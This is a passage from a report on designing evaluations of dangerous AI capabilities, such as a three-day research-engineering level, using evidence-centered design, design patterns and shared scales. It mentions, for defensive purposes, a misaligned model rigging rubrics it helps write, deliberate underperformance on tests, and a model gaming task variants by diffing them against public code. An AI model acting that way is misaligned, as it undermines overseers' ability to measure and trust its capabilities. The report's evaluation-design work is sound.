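One objection to a calendar is that a dangerous model may come out just after a report. If releases fall at random between coverage dates, the average wait is half an interval until the next date, plus up to 30 days for the report. The total is up to about 11 weeks with a report every three months and 17 weeks with one every six. Since the median leading model stays at the top for about seven weeks, a leading model would often be replaced before its report appeared.

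Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one. This is sensible, but Anthropic makes these determinations itself and needs test results to do so.

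A short test may not show whether the difference between two models is significant in the policy's sense. Suppose the last analysed model solved 10 of 20 tasks and the new one solves 14. The same kind of calculation as before gives about a 90% chance that the new model's true success rate is higher at all, but the increase could still be too small to count as significant. Several modest improvements could also add up to a large one without triggering a separate analysis. Anthropic counts the analysis in an earlier system card as a public one, so the point of comparison can move up with every release. Evaluators could prevent this by always comparing new models with the last one that went through a full assessment.

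Such delays already occur. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review came out, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, one in August–September and another in September–October.

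A release date can also be a late trigger. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In an undated post, METR argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, partly because someone could steal an unreleased model. If outside evaluators got access on the same day as employees, a six-week window would be longer than any of the recent ones described earlier, and long enough to replace a few broken tasks.

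## Which lighter versions exist, and what does each leave out?

Educational testers and AI researchers have published several lighter versions of ECD. Some reduce the documentation, one uses a single template for a whole testing system, and another starts from results that already exist. Shortening only the design documents could save at most a fifth of the work estimated earlier for the three-day engineering test. To save more, evaluators have to collect less evidence and usually make a weaker claim.

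### Shortcuts for expert committees

Hendrickson and colleagues proposed their shortcuts in 2013, after the AP committees had struggled to learn the full method. One concerns think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. Researchers often sort the remarks into categories and check whether two people sort them alike. The shortcut is to have subject experts read the reports without formally sorting the remarks. Without the counts and the measure of agreement, the designers can still claim that a task brought out the intended reasoning in the cases the experts read, but can't say how often it does.

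Engineers could read the logs of an earlier AI model in the same way. One careful reader may be enough to notice that the model sped up a training run by skipping part of the training. But if the committee needs to know whether that happens in 2% or 20% of runs, someone has to count the runs in which it happens.

Experts can also answer guided questions instead of writing task models. For the three-day test, the questions might be which of the four kinds of job the task belongs to, what a strong engineer would do that a weak one wouldn't, and how a model could pass without doing the work. An engineer who has never heard of ECD can answer these in an afternoon. But this version leaves out a record of which features of the task may vary. The answers support a claim about the existing tasks, but they are little help to the next team if it has to write 20 more of equal difficulty.

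Another suggestion is to draft a few task models early, so that the committee finds out sooner whether its claims are too broad, though it may have to discard some of the drafts. If the designers later write the remaining task models, they can support the same claim as with full ECD. If they run out of time after drafting models for speed-up and reproduction tasks, they should limit the claim to those two kinds of task.

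The last shortcut is a checklist for iteration. When the designers change one part of the test, they go through a list of other parts that may need to change too, instead of reviewing every document. For example, if they raise the success threshold from 50% to 80%, the checklist should help them notice that 14 successes in 20 tasks no longer support "reached". They can still miss a problem that nobody thought to list, which could leave the claim unsupported.

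### One template for a whole testing system

Dynamic Learning Maps (DLM) is a testing system for American students with significant cognitive disabilities. These students differ so much that an ordinary test format won't suit many of them. About 9% do not yet communicate with words or other symbols, according to Bechard, Karvonen and Erickson in *Opportunities and Challenges of Applying Cognitive Process Dimensions to Map-Based Learning*.

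Bechard, Clark and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Use of Evidence-Centered Design to Develop Learning Maps-Based Assessments* that evidence-based design can take a lot of time and resources. To address this, they developed a task template based on ECD principles for a test that 18 states used to hold schools accountable. With a template, designers can work out much of the reasoning once, and writers don't need a separate task model for every skill. But a skill that doesn't fit the template is hard to test well. The template can support narrow claims about one skill at one level of difficulty better than a broad claim about a student's ability in mathematics.

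People still had to check the questions written with the template. The Dynamic Learning Maps Consortium's *Item and Test Development* gives figures for 2020–21, when the consortium deliberately wrote less than usual. After a day of refresher training, 11 writers produced 48 testlets (short sets of questions that students take together) between February and April. In the same school year, 55 reviewers examined 394 testlets, with separate panels for content, accessibility and bias. They first rated the testlets individually, then discussed their disagreements in 49 four-hour meetings. Two people led each meeting, so the leaders alone spent 392 hours.

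The reviewers recommended accepting most of the material, but the mathematics team still made 272 major revisions to questions and rejected 13 testlets, while the English team made one major revision and rejected none. The approach evidently worked much better in English than in mathematics, and an AI evaluator who moves a template from cybersecurity to biology could likewise find that it works less well there.

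The consortium also retired 306 testlets, 9% of the total, because they didn't fit its statistical model. It could check this because so many students take the test. In 2020–21 they completed 287,704 test sessions with a pool of 3,149 testlets, or about 91 sessions per testlet. AI evaluators may have only five or ten suitable models to try a task on, and several of those may come from the same company, so the evaluators would have to find most of the bad tasks by reading them.

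For the three-day test, one template could contain the opening brief, the ban on human help and the checks for cheating. For each task, writers would add the code base, the target and a program that checks whether the model met the target. That would work for speeding up a training run, but less well for finding out why a run fails, because a program may not be able to judge the model's explanation.

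### Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design

Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, the framework that *ECBD* introduced in 2024, is mostly an adaptation of ECD's third layer, the assessment framework. Designers first write down who will use the result and what for. They then work through five modules:

- the capability module defines the ability they want to measure;
- the content module covers the pool of test items;
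- the adaptation module covers how they prompt the AI model, give it examples or retrain it for the test;
- the assembly module covers which items they use and whether those are enough;
- the evidence module covers how they score each response and combine the scores.

For each module, the designers describe their choice, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. In the adaptation module of the three-day test, they might state that the model can use 5 million tokens per attempt (describe), explain that more tokens are unlikely to change the result (justify), and attach results from an earlier model at 2, 5 and 10 million tokens (support). A worksheet turns this process into 20 questions.

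The adaptation module is the most useful change for AI evaluators. In school testing, designers have to decide how a question looks on the page and what the teacher may say. A language model's score can depend heavily on its prompt, and a change of scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.6 across the 40-hour mark in Anthropic's test. Recording the prompt and scaffold helps readers judge whether two scores are comparable.

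The framework leaves out domain analysis and domain modeling as separate layers. The worksheet does ask for evidence that the capability is well defined, but designers could answer by citing an earlier paper, without interviewing any engineers. This is a serious omission for dangerous capabilities, because much of the threat modelling belongs in those two layers. None of the 20 questions asks directly for rival explanations, and designers still need other methods to build and pilot the test.

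A team with good evidence for every answer could support nearly the same claim as with full ECD, at least in a field that others have already analysed. If the team can only describe its choices, it can report a score and explain how it got that score, but it can't support a claim about a capability level.

The researchers tried the worksheet on three existing benchmarks. BoolQ consists of real yes/no questions that people asked. SuperGLUE combines eight older datasets to measure general language understanding, and HELM is a larger collection that its creators keep updating. For each benchmark, one researcher read the original paper and filled in the worksheet, and at least two others checked the answers.

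They found gaps in every module. SuperGLUE treated causal reasoning as part of language understanding without defining it or explaining the connection. HELM reused BoolQ's questions to measure social bias, among other things, though the questions weren't written for that purpose and the paper gave no reason to think they would work. HELM also used at most 1,000 items from each dataset without describing exactly how they were chosen. Only HELM had a fixed prompting method, with five examples. The benchmark papers often justified their scoring methods as standard or previously used.

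One of HELM's measures of bias shows what the "justify" step can add. It counts words associated with demographic groups, such as Hispanic surnames, in a model's output and compares the counts with an equal split between the groups. The word lists are well documented, and a reader who checked only whether the method was reproducible would have found no problem. But the researchers found little explanation of why the creators chose those groups, or why a fair model should mention all of them equally often.

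These case studies are good evidence that the worksheet helps people find gaps in published benchmarks, but they don't show whether designers who use it build better ones, since the researchers analysed finished benchmarks and left a study with benchmark creators for later. They also read only the main papers, so some of the reasons they found missing may be on a website or in a code repository. They warn that the documentation and experiments could be expensive, and that people may treat the worksheet as a checklist. Their own approach, in which a few people briefly examine somebody else's test before relying on it, probably saves the most time.

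### Starting from results that already exist

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Measurement to Meaning* and don't require a new test. They think building a tailored evaluation for every claim would be intractable, and there are already more benchmarks than anyone can easily track. Their framework can guide the design of new tests, but they developed it mainly to work out which claims existing results can support.

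The evaluator first states the claim and decides whether it is about a criterion or a construct. People can observe a criterion directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, but can only infer a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then asks whether the test measured the same thing the claim is about and, if it didn't, whether getting from the test result to the claim requires an inference about a construct.

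Salaudeen and colleagues imagine an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They consider two claims based on this result. The first, that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, is quite close to what the test measured. The second, that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, needs much more evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and contest problems reveal little about either.

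The evaluator can then concentrate on the kinds of validity that matter for the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues name five: content (whether the test covers the relevant cases), criterion (whether it agrees with or predicts some other accepted measure), construct (whether it captures the intended concept), external (whether it holds in other settings), and consequential (whether it has acceptable effects when people use the results). For a claim about an observable criterion, some of these need very little work, so the framework saves time compared with a method that requires the same documents for every claim.

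Suppose evaluators have a week to test a new model for the three-day level, and they know only that it fixes 80% of the bugs in a set of small Python projects. After checking that the test projects were typical and that the fixes weren't in the training data, they could reasonably claim that the model will fix most similar bugs in other small projects. To claim that it can do three days of research engineering, they would need evidence, which this result doesn't provide, that bug-fixing reflects engineering ability in general and that this ability carries over to work perhaps 50 times as long.

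This version leaves out the new tasks, the human baselines and most of the design documents, and can support claims close to what somebody has already measured. But a developer's safety framework may require broader claims. A committee can't decide whether a model has reached a three-day capability level from a finding that it is good at small bugs, however sound that finding is. Still, it's better for the committee to know that the question is open than to accept the 80% as an answer. Evaluators should write the claim down before they look at the scores, because a high score makes it tempting to widen the claim.

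### Language models as test designers

Designers could also keep every layer of ECD and have a language model do some of the writing. It could turn a committee's notes into candidate claims, fill in a task shell in 50 ways, or draft a scoring rubric. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* cites related earlier work. In 2013 Huff and colleagues showed how task models could guide software that generates test questions by specifying the features every question had to keep. In 2026 Yang and colleagues described a system for developing science tests in which several language-model agents each handle a different part of the design.

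There is little evidence on how well models can write variations on good tasks for AI capability tests. The models in METR's trial failed to design useful evaluations, but writing a variation is easier and might still save engineers time.

The prompt-engineering study reports much better numbers, but for a different task. It tested whether a language model scores essays more accurately when people write its instructions according to ECD. The researchers took 1,500 stories by students in grades 6, 7 and 8, which trained raters had already scored from 0 to 4. An open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every story under six kinds of prompt: three common prompting methods, each with and without ECD.

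The ECD prompt specified what the score was meant to show about the student, described the task, and gave the rubric. It told the model to identify evidence in the story before choosing a score, and to consider whether something other than writing ability, such as copying or the length of the response, could explain that evidence. The model also had to explain its score so that a reviewer could check it.

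The table combines the three grades for exact agreement with the human score. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Testers generally consider values above 0.7 acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

| Prompting method | Exact agreement without ECD | Exact agreement with ECD | Weighted kappa without ECD | Weighted kappa with ECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
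| Instructions only (zero-shot) | 45.9% | 53.5% | 0.63–0.64 | 0.68–0.73 |
| With scored examples (few-shot) | 48.3% | 69.9% | 0.69–0.71 | 0.81–0.89 |
| With step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) | 41.4% | 50.9% | 0.50–0.55 | 0.62–0.67 |

ECD helped in every comparison, and it helped most when the prompt included examples. Some of that gain may have little to do with ECD. Examples in ordinary few-shot prompting contain only a response and its score, but each of the five ECD examples also included an analysis of the evidence and the reason for the score. A prompt with the same explanations and no ECD vocabulary might have done as well. Experts also had to write those explanations in advance, which added work early to save work later.

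Even with the best prompt, the model's score differed from the human score about 30% of the time, while two human raters agreed exactly on about 91% of responses. The experiment covered only one language model and three writing tasks. An evaluator can conclude from it that careful instructions improve a model's scoring, but not that a model can write the rubric, since the rubrics didn't come from the model.

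### Expert review and shared blind spots

If a language model can draft tasks in minutes, expert review becomes the bottleneck. Suppose each draft takes *r* hours to review and a share *q* of the drafts are usable. Each usable task then takes *r*/*q* hours of review on average. The earlier estimate for writing a task by hand was 40 hours, so if a review takes 4 hours, the drafts save time only when more than one in ten is usable.

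If half of the machine-written drafts are usable, getting 30 tasks takes 240 hours of review instead of 1,200 hours of writing. That would save 960 hours, or 22% of the whole estimate, which is more than a team could save by skipping the first three layers. But the 1,920 hours of human baselines remain. Reviewers must also be able to recognise a subtle flaw in a three-day engineering task, and they can't take part in the baseline for a task they have reviewed. A small field could run out of experts sooner with machine-written drafts than without them, because reviewers would see many tasks that never get used.

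Reviewers also miss faults. Suppose 30% of draft tasks have faulty scoring programs, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and accepts every sound draft. About 8% of the accepted tasks will still be faulty, or between one and two in a test of 20. A second, equally good reviewer who makes independent mistakes would reduce this to under 2%, but one who misses exactly the same faults as the first would leave it at 8%.

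The main worry about using one language model to help test another is that they may share blind spots, since both have probably learned from much of the same text. Suppose a model drafts a rubric for finding out why a training run fails, and its answer key gives a plausible but wrong cause. A second language model might well approve the rubric. A new model that makes the same mistake would then get full marks, while an engineer who finds the real cause would get none.

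The essay experiment shows that a model's scoring errors can be systematic. Under all six prompts, the model gave too many scores of 2, the middle of the scale. In the worst case, it gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, while the human raters gave a 2 to 20%. Running the same scorer again wouldn't cancel out this error. If a capability level depends on the top of a scale, the committee could miss the performances it needs to know about.

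Using a drafting model from a different developer may reduce the overlap but may not eliminate it. It's also unwise to let the model under test write its own tasks or rubrics, because it would know what the evaluators are looking for, and a misaligned model could deliberately make the scoring lenient or strict. Human experts can list their rival explanations before they read the model's draft, so the draft doesn't limit what they consider.

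Evaluators could also estimate how many faults their reviewers miss, whether the reviewers are people or models, by planting 20 known faults in a batch of drafts and counting how many are found. If a reviewer finds 16, the catch rate is probably between 60% and 90%. That range is wide, but most evaluators know less than that about their reviewers now. The planted faults should include some that language models tend to overlook, or the test will only show that models find the faults they are good at finding.

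AI reviewers have found faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, and for now they seem more useful for checking human work than for replacing it. If an AI reviewer misses a fault during such a check, the test is no worse than it was, provided that people don't check less carefully because a machine has already looked.

### One page for the three-day claim

Suppose the developer from the running example is about to release a smaller, cheaper model, and outside evaluators have one week. They have 20 private tasks that take engineers about eight hours each, but none that take three days. They want to see whether they can rule out the three-day level. The record below follows the ECBD worksheet, with the claim written before the test and a row added for rival explanations. All the details are invented.

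| Part of the design | Choice | Reason | Evidence on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Tell the release committee whether it can rule out the three-day level | One week is too short to test the level directly | The committee approved this question before testing |
| Claim | The model fails at least half of eight-hour engineering tasks, so it has not reached the three-day level | Three-day jobs of the same kinds are harder than eight-hour ones | An earlier model did worse on longer tasks in all four kinds of job |
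| Tasks | Five tasks from each of the four kinds of job | Research engineers named these as common jobs | Measured human times for 8 tasks, estimates for 12 |
| Elicitation | The scaffold that worked best with an earlier model; 5 million tokens per attempt | A weak setup could hide the ability | Pilot on the earlier model; nothing yet for this one |
| Selection | All 20 tasks, one attempt each | The evaluators have no others of this length | Calculation: 6 successes or fewer would be enough to rule out the level |
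| Scoring | 1 point if the result passes every check; an engineer reads every failed attempt | A false failure could lead to a wrong "not reached" | Correct human solutions passed the checks on 15 tasks; no trial on the other 5 |
| Decision rule | "Not reached" if the chance of a true success rate above 50% is below 5%; otherwise "undetermined" | Success on eight-hour tasks would not show that the model can work for three days | Same probability calculation as in the full design |
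| Rival explanations for failure | Broken tools, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance | Each could make a capable model fail | Log reading for the first; only the old pilot for the second; none for the third |

Two designers could probably fill this in over three days (48 hours of work in total) if the tasks and the pilot results already existed. The last column is the most useful part for the committee. From it, the committee can see that the evaluators guessed the human times for 12 tasks and have no evidence against deliberate underperformance, and can ask for more work on either before relying on the result.

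The test can't return "reached" because the evaluators dropped the three-day tasks and baselines needed to support that result. The committee should agree in advance that if the result is "undetermined", the stronger security stays in place until someone has run a full test. That result is likely for a leading model, since even METR's lowest, admittedly shaky, estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was above eight hours.

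Now suppose the smaller model solves 5 of the 20 tasks. By the calculation used earlier, the probability that its true success rate is above 50% is about 1.3%, so the answer is "not reached". Then the engineer who reads the 15 failed attempts finds that a broken tool spoiled some of them. If the evaluators discard three of those tasks, the model has solved 5 of 17, and the probability rises to 4.8%, which is still just low enough for "not reached". If they discard a fourth, it rises to 7.2% and the answer changes to "undetermined".

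## How much time do reusable design patterns save?

Nobody seems to have shown that design patterns save much time, although the people who developed them for testing expected them to. A design pattern is a reusable outline of an assessment argument for one ability, and designers can make many task models from it. The best timing data come from a study on Minnesota's state science test. Storyboards made with a related tool took an average of 23 minutes less than the others, out of nearly 12 hours of work, and that difference could easily be due to chance. AI evaluators might save more, but mostly if they can also reuse their human baselines.

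### From buildings to science tests

The idea of design patterns comes from architecture. In 1977 Christopher Alexander and his colleagues published *A Pattern Language*, a collection of recurring problems in building, each with the core of a solution. *Design Patterns* (Liu and Haertel, 2011) gives the example of a room that should be sunny but shouldn't overheat on summer afternoons. The pattern provides a range of options and factors to weigh, such as how much direct light the room needs and what the materials cost, but doesn't specify how large to make the window. In 1994 a group of software engineers wrote similar patterns for problems that recur across programs.

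Principled Assessment Designs for Inquiry (PADI), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, brought design patterns to science testing in the early 2000s. *Design patterns for assessing science inquiry* (Mislevy, Hamel and colleagues, 2002) explains that tests of scientific inquiry require expertise in science, task writing, statistics and software, which one person rarely has. A pattern sets out the argument in plain words, so a science teacher can write one and a statistician can work from it. The project's online library grew to more than 160 patterns.

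According to *Using the Principled Assessment Design in Inquiry (PADI) System* (Vendlinski, Haertel and colleagues, 2013), a PADI pattern has 22 parts, but only eight are essential to the argument. The table gives those eight, with examples based on a pattern for revising a scientific model.

| Part | What designers write there | Example: revising a scientific model |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the evidence bears on the ability (the warrant) | People who reason with models must be able to change one that doesn't fit |
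| Focal ability | What the claim is about | Noticing that a model needs revision, revising it and justifying the change |
| Additional abilities | What else a task may require | Knowledge of the subject; familiarity with the type of task |
| Work products | What the test-taker produces | A revised model; a written explanation |
| Observations | What to look for in the work | Whether the revision fixes what was wrong |
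| Rubrics | Ways to score the work | A scoring guide for the explanation |
| Fixed features | What every task must have | A model that is inadequate in some way, and a chance to revise it |
| Variable features | What may differ between tasks | Complexity of the model; familiarity of the situation; amount of prompting |

Designers have to decide whether each additional ability a question requires is part of the claim, and the pattern prompts them to check. Vendlinski and colleagues give the example of a two-digit addition test whose questions require good reading skills. A child who fails may be unable to add or unable to read the questions. If the claim is only about addition, the designers should make the questions easier to read.

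### One pattern, hundreds of tasks

The PADI researchers used this pattern to build a task-writing "wizard", a program that leads a writer through a series of questions and assembles the answers into a task (Mislevy, Schank and colleagues, 2013, *A "Wizard" for Authoring Scenario-Based Tasks, Using Evidence-Centered Design Principles and Structures*). In every task, the student revises a food web, a diagram of which species eat which, to account for the arrival of an invasive species. In the researchers' example, Burmese pythons have spread through the Florida Everglades, where they eat birds, mammals and occasionally alligators.

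The pattern leaves many choices open, and the expert team settled some of them to create a task model. The student receives the original food web instead of building one, gets strong hints that it needs revision, and revises it only once. The story always follows change over time. The writer then chooses the species, the ecosystem and how complicated the food web is, and supplies text and pictures for five scenes. For each scene, the writer can adapt a suggested question or write a new one. North America has hundreds of invasive species, so the wizard could produce hundreds of tasks.

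The writer still has to know the science and the students. A wizard that covers a narrower family of tasks can do more of the writer's work, but it is useful for fewer tests. Mislevy and colleagues mention an extreme case, the British Army's recruitment test, in which software generates a different but parallel set of questions for every candidate. This requires experts to solve every design problem in advance, which is much easier for short reasoning questions than for an engineering task that takes three days.

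### What the Minnesota studies measured

The research institute SRI International and the test publisher Pearson tried these tools on Minnesota's science test. The test presents each group of questions within a short illustrated story, and developers start with a storyboard of four or five scenes. Fulkerson, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Narrative Structures in the Development of Scenario-Based Science Assessments*, report that all 76 existing storyboards fitted one of six plots, such as "investigation" or "cause and effect". They called these plots narrative structures and later added them to the design patterns.

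In January 2008 they tested whether knowing the six plots helped writers. They divided 12 writers (16, according to a later project report) into two groups with similar experience, but not at random. One group got 25 minutes of training before its first outline. The other got the same training at the end of the day, and the organisers then encouraged everybody to use the plots at home. So the main comparison was between eight storyboards written using the plots and eight written without them.

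Writers and reviewers together spent an average of 679 minutes on each storyboard that used the plots and 702 minutes on each of the others, a difference of about 3%. Writers who used the plots spent longer on the outline (84 minutes compared with 60) and less time on the storyboard itself (198 compared with 225), as one would hope if planning paid off, but none of the timing differences was statistically significant.

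Pearson's reviewers also rated each storyboard on seven criteria, for a maximum of 14 points. Storyboards that used the plots averaged 12.13, compared with 10.63 for the others. This result is more encouraging, although it also wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Grade level may explain the difference, because half of the storyboards that used the plots were for grades 3 to 5, compared with one of the other eight, and it may be easier to write a clear storyboard for younger children. Outside panels accepted both kinds at the same rate.

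The writers didn't think the plots made them faster. They said the hard part was finding a topic that fitted all the standards in an assignment, and a plot doesn't supply a topic. They expected the plots to help new writers, though. Fulkerson and colleagues called their findings inconclusive but recommended using the plots because they seemed to do no harm.

A second study, in April 2009, tested full design patterns. *Leveraging Evidence-Centered Design in Large-Scale Test Development* (Snow, Fulkerson and colleagues, 2010) describes how ten experienced writers each had an hour to write a storyboard and one multiple-choice question. Six had 30 minutes of training and a pattern they could choose to use, and four had neither. The researchers recorded how the writers worked, surveyed them and held a focus group. The study could show how writers used a pattern, but it was poorly suited to measuring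 time saved because the groups were small and everyone had the same one-hour limit.

Vendlinski and colleagues later summarised research suggesting that patterns gave writers ideas, helped them plan, made a set of tasks less repetitive and kept questions close to the standards. These benefits are plausible, but neither the summary nor the report on the wizard gives figures for speed or quality. The evidence on patterns and the wizard is therefore mostly the opinion of the people who made or used them.

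Haertel and Mislevy's *Evidence-Centered Design in Large Scale Science Assessment* lists the effect on development time among the things the project intended to evaluate. It also gives a timetable for a workshop in which writers go from choosing a topic to a finished set of scenes and question ideas in about four hours. The writers in the 2008 study took about five hours per storyboard, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the four hours is a planned time and the two products weren't quite the same.

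Snow and colleagues found in Minnesota that giving writers a pattern isn't enough. They first had to understand how people write storyboards, which is a messy process with many constraints. For *Informing Design Patterns Using Research on Item Writing Expertise*, Nichols and Fulkerson (2010) had three expert writers think aloud while they wrote questions. The study started from a theory that writers often get stuck and move on by dropping a constraint they had taken for granted. If that is right, a list of variable features might help most when a writer is stuck, because it shows some things the writer is free to change.

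### A pattern for the three-day claim

The hypothetical test of three-day engineering work covers four kinds of job, and each would probably need its own design pattern. The pattern below is for finding out why a training run fails. As noted earlier, this job is a poor fit for a single template because a program may not be able to judge the model's explanation. In this pattern, the designers plant the fault themselves, so they know the right answer.

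| Part | Finding out why a training run fails |
|---|---|
| Rationale | An engineer who understands a failure can tell which changes will cure it and which won't |
| Focal ability | Finding the cause of a failure by running and reading experiments |
| Additional abilities | Writing code in the project's language (part of the claim); recognising a famous bug from memory (a rival explanation) |
| Work products | The repaired code, the record of experiments and a written diagnosis |
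| Observations | The repaired run reaches the target error; the diagnosis names the planted fault |
| Rubric | 1 point if both are true on a clean machine, otherwise 0 |
| Fixed features | A failure that happens every time; a cause the brief doesn't name; at least one plausible wrong cause; enough computing budget to test both |
| Variable features that should change difficulty | Length: how many faults there are to find. Ambiguity: how many causes fit the symptoms. Feedback: whether a wrong repair fails in a minute or after six hours |
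| Variable features that should not matter | Names of files and variables; the subject of the training text; the order of the documents |

To get a task model, the designers might choose a scenario in which a small language model's error stops falling partway through training. Each task would have one fault, three plausible causes and a six-hour wait for feedback. In one task, the program that loads the data keeps repeating the same file. In another, the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, drops to zero too soon. These faults cause similar symptoms but need different repairs. The designers would still need engineers to confirm that each task takes about three days.

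Changing the features that should not matter is also a useful check. If an older AI model solves a task much less often after someone renames the files, it was probably relying on something it had seen before. The check requires only computing time, but it takes many runs. By the standard formula with a 5% significance threshold, evaluators would need nearly 100 attempts at each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 60% to 40%. They could easily do these runs in the months before a three-day evaluation window, but not during it.

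### Near-copies and learned tricks

If a task's solution gets into the training data, evaluators can replace the task with a variant that has a different planted fault, which makes the memorised answer useless. They can keep the same argument and don't have to ask their experts again what good engineering looks like.

But variants of one pattern can share a weakness. Suppose the designers always plant the fault in a copy of some public software. A model could download the original, compare the two versions line by line, and find the fault without running any experiments. It would get full marks on every variant but might be bad at diagnosing a real failure, where there is no correct version to compare with. The designers would have to change the pattern, not just the fault, for example by using private code or faults that arise only when two correct pieces of software interact.

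Even without such an obvious trick, a model's results on variants of one pattern will tend to be similar. If a test has *n* tasks, with *m* from each pattern, and the correlation between results within a pattern is *ρ*, it gives about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent tasks. The three-day test has 20 tasks, five from each pattern, so with a correlation of 0.5 it is equivalent to about 6.7 independent tasks. In the earlier calculation, 14 successes in 20 gave a 96% probability that the model succeeds more than half the time. With this correlation, the probability falls to roughly 83%, so the committee could no longer say "reached". Adding 20 more variants of the same four patterns would raise the equivalent number of independent tasks only to 7.3, while adding two new patterns with five tasks each would raise it to 10.

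Evaluators should therefore hold back some of the patterns as well as the tasks. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of variants of one pattern, even by accident, evaluators will find out only by testing the same ability with a different pattern.

### Difficulty for people and for models

A list of variable features helps designers control difficulty, but the Minnesota patterns draw on what makes science tasks hard for children. The same features may not affect AI models the same way. For example, people could solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 all along, while the best AI score rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months.

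In the pattern for failing runs, a six-hour wait for feedback is a burden for an engineer, who may lose track of the problem overnight. The wait may not affect a model, but the model could do badly if the logs are too long for its context window. An obscure bug can be hard for an engineer but easy for a model trained on the one web page about it. Mislevy and colleagues suggest that a writer could set the food web on an alien planet to test reasoning instead of familiarity. AI evaluators could similarly invent a programming language, though they would then have to check that the task still resembled research engineering.

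Evaluators can find out which features affect model performance by running several older models on pairs of tasks that differ in only one feature. They still need to time people for the three-day claim. If a feature changes how long people take but has no effect on models, evaluators can't assume that a model that handles the easy version will struggle with the hard one, though the pattern itself isn't mistaken.

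### Reusing an argument and reusing software

AI evaluators already reuse a good deal of software. For example, UK AISI's Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework with shared code for giving a model tasks and tools and for scoring what it does, so each team doesn't have to write that code itself.

Snow and colleagues distinguish design patterns from PADI's task templates. Design patterns help with the ideas in a test, such as which features a task needs and what to look for in the answer. Task templates handle the technical side, such as scoring code and how the task appears on screen, so they provide "mechanical rather than conceptual leverage". Inspect is closer to a task template. It can make a test quicker to run, but a correct answer will still fail if the hidden tests require a function name that isn't in the problem description, as in SWE-bench Verified.

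The two kinds of reuse work well together. Once a team has a pattern for failing runs, it can write the clean-machine check as a module and use it in every task. But a loophole in a shared scoring program could affect all 20 tasks, rather than the single task it would affect if each had its own hand-written program.

### Where AI evaluators could save time

A testing programme won't change its methods just to make questions cheaper if writing them is a small part of its costs. Writing takes a larger share for AI tasks, but how large depends on what else the test requires. In the earlier estimate for the three-day test, writing tasks took 1,200 of 4,268 hours, or 28%. Without the human baselines, the share would be 51%.

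Suppose each pattern takes 80 hours to write and halves the time for a task from 40 hours to 20. After four tasks, it has saved as much time as it took to write. With four patterns and 30 tasks, the team saves a net 280 hours on the first version of the test, or about 7% of the total. If the patterns saved only 3% per task, as the plots may have done in Minnesota, each would need about 67 tasks to make up for the time spent writing it. Nobody knows whether the saving for AI tasks is closer to 50% or 3%. The Minnesota writers were experienced and already used the plots without realising it, so they had little to gain. AI evaluators have fewer such habits, and a good pattern might save them a lot of false starts.

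Design patterns help more when the team has to replace a leaked set, because the patterns already exist. By the same estimate, writing, piloting and baselining a new set from scratch would take 3,300 hours. Halving the writing time saves 600 hours, or 18%. If the team could also time engineers on just five of the 20 new tasks and reuse the old times for the other 15, it would save another 1,440 hours, bringing the total down to 1,260.

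That second saving is much larger but riskier. Variants can differ in difficulty, and timing three engineers on each of five tasks would reveal only a large shift. The engineers also have to be new to the pattern, because someone who has already spent three days on one of these faults will probably find the next one faster. A team that reuses old times should record them as estimates and time more of the new tasks if a model's score is near the threshold.

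## Can developers and safety institutes share one model of proficiency?

Developers and safety institutes could save more time by sharing one proficiency model than by each reusing its own design patterns. They would then work from the same set of abilities and the same account of how those abilities relate. They can already share definitions, and for some abilities they could probably put their scores on a common scale. Sharing tasks would save the most work, but secrecy and rivalry make it much harder. No group appears to have done all three for a dangerous capability.

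### What each kind of sharing would save

Suppose three institutes want to test for the three-day engineering level. If they agree on what "unaided", "completes" and "three days" mean, they can do most of the first three layers of ECD together, though each would still have to build its own test. The earlier estimate for those layers was 848 hours, so doing them once instead of three times would save up to 1,696 hours, minus the time they spend in meetings.

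A common scale lets one institute use another's results. If an American team has tested a model and a British team can convert the score to its own scale, the British team knows before its testing window opens whether the model is near the relevant proficiency level. It can then skip the easy tasks or spend its three days on a different question. This saves few hours of labour, but at a time when evaluators have the fewest to spare.

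An institute that borrowed a finished set of tasks would save about 3,300 hours of writing, piloting and baselining. Its scores would also be directly comparable with the lender's if both gave the tasks the same way. But the tasks could leak from any institute that held them, and a broken task would distort everyone's results.

### How to link two scales

The simplest model for a common scale is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability *P* that a test-taker with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b*:

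*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. The chance depends only on the difference between ability (*θ*) and difficulty (*b*), so each evaluator can set zero anywhere on the scale. Institute A might set zero at the average difficulty of its own tasks, and institute B might do the same with different tasks. A score of 1.2 from A would then mean something different from a score of 1.2 from B.

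The institutes can find the conversion with anchor tasks, which both of them give. In this invented example they have three.

| Anchor task | Difficulty on A's scale | Difficulty on B's scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
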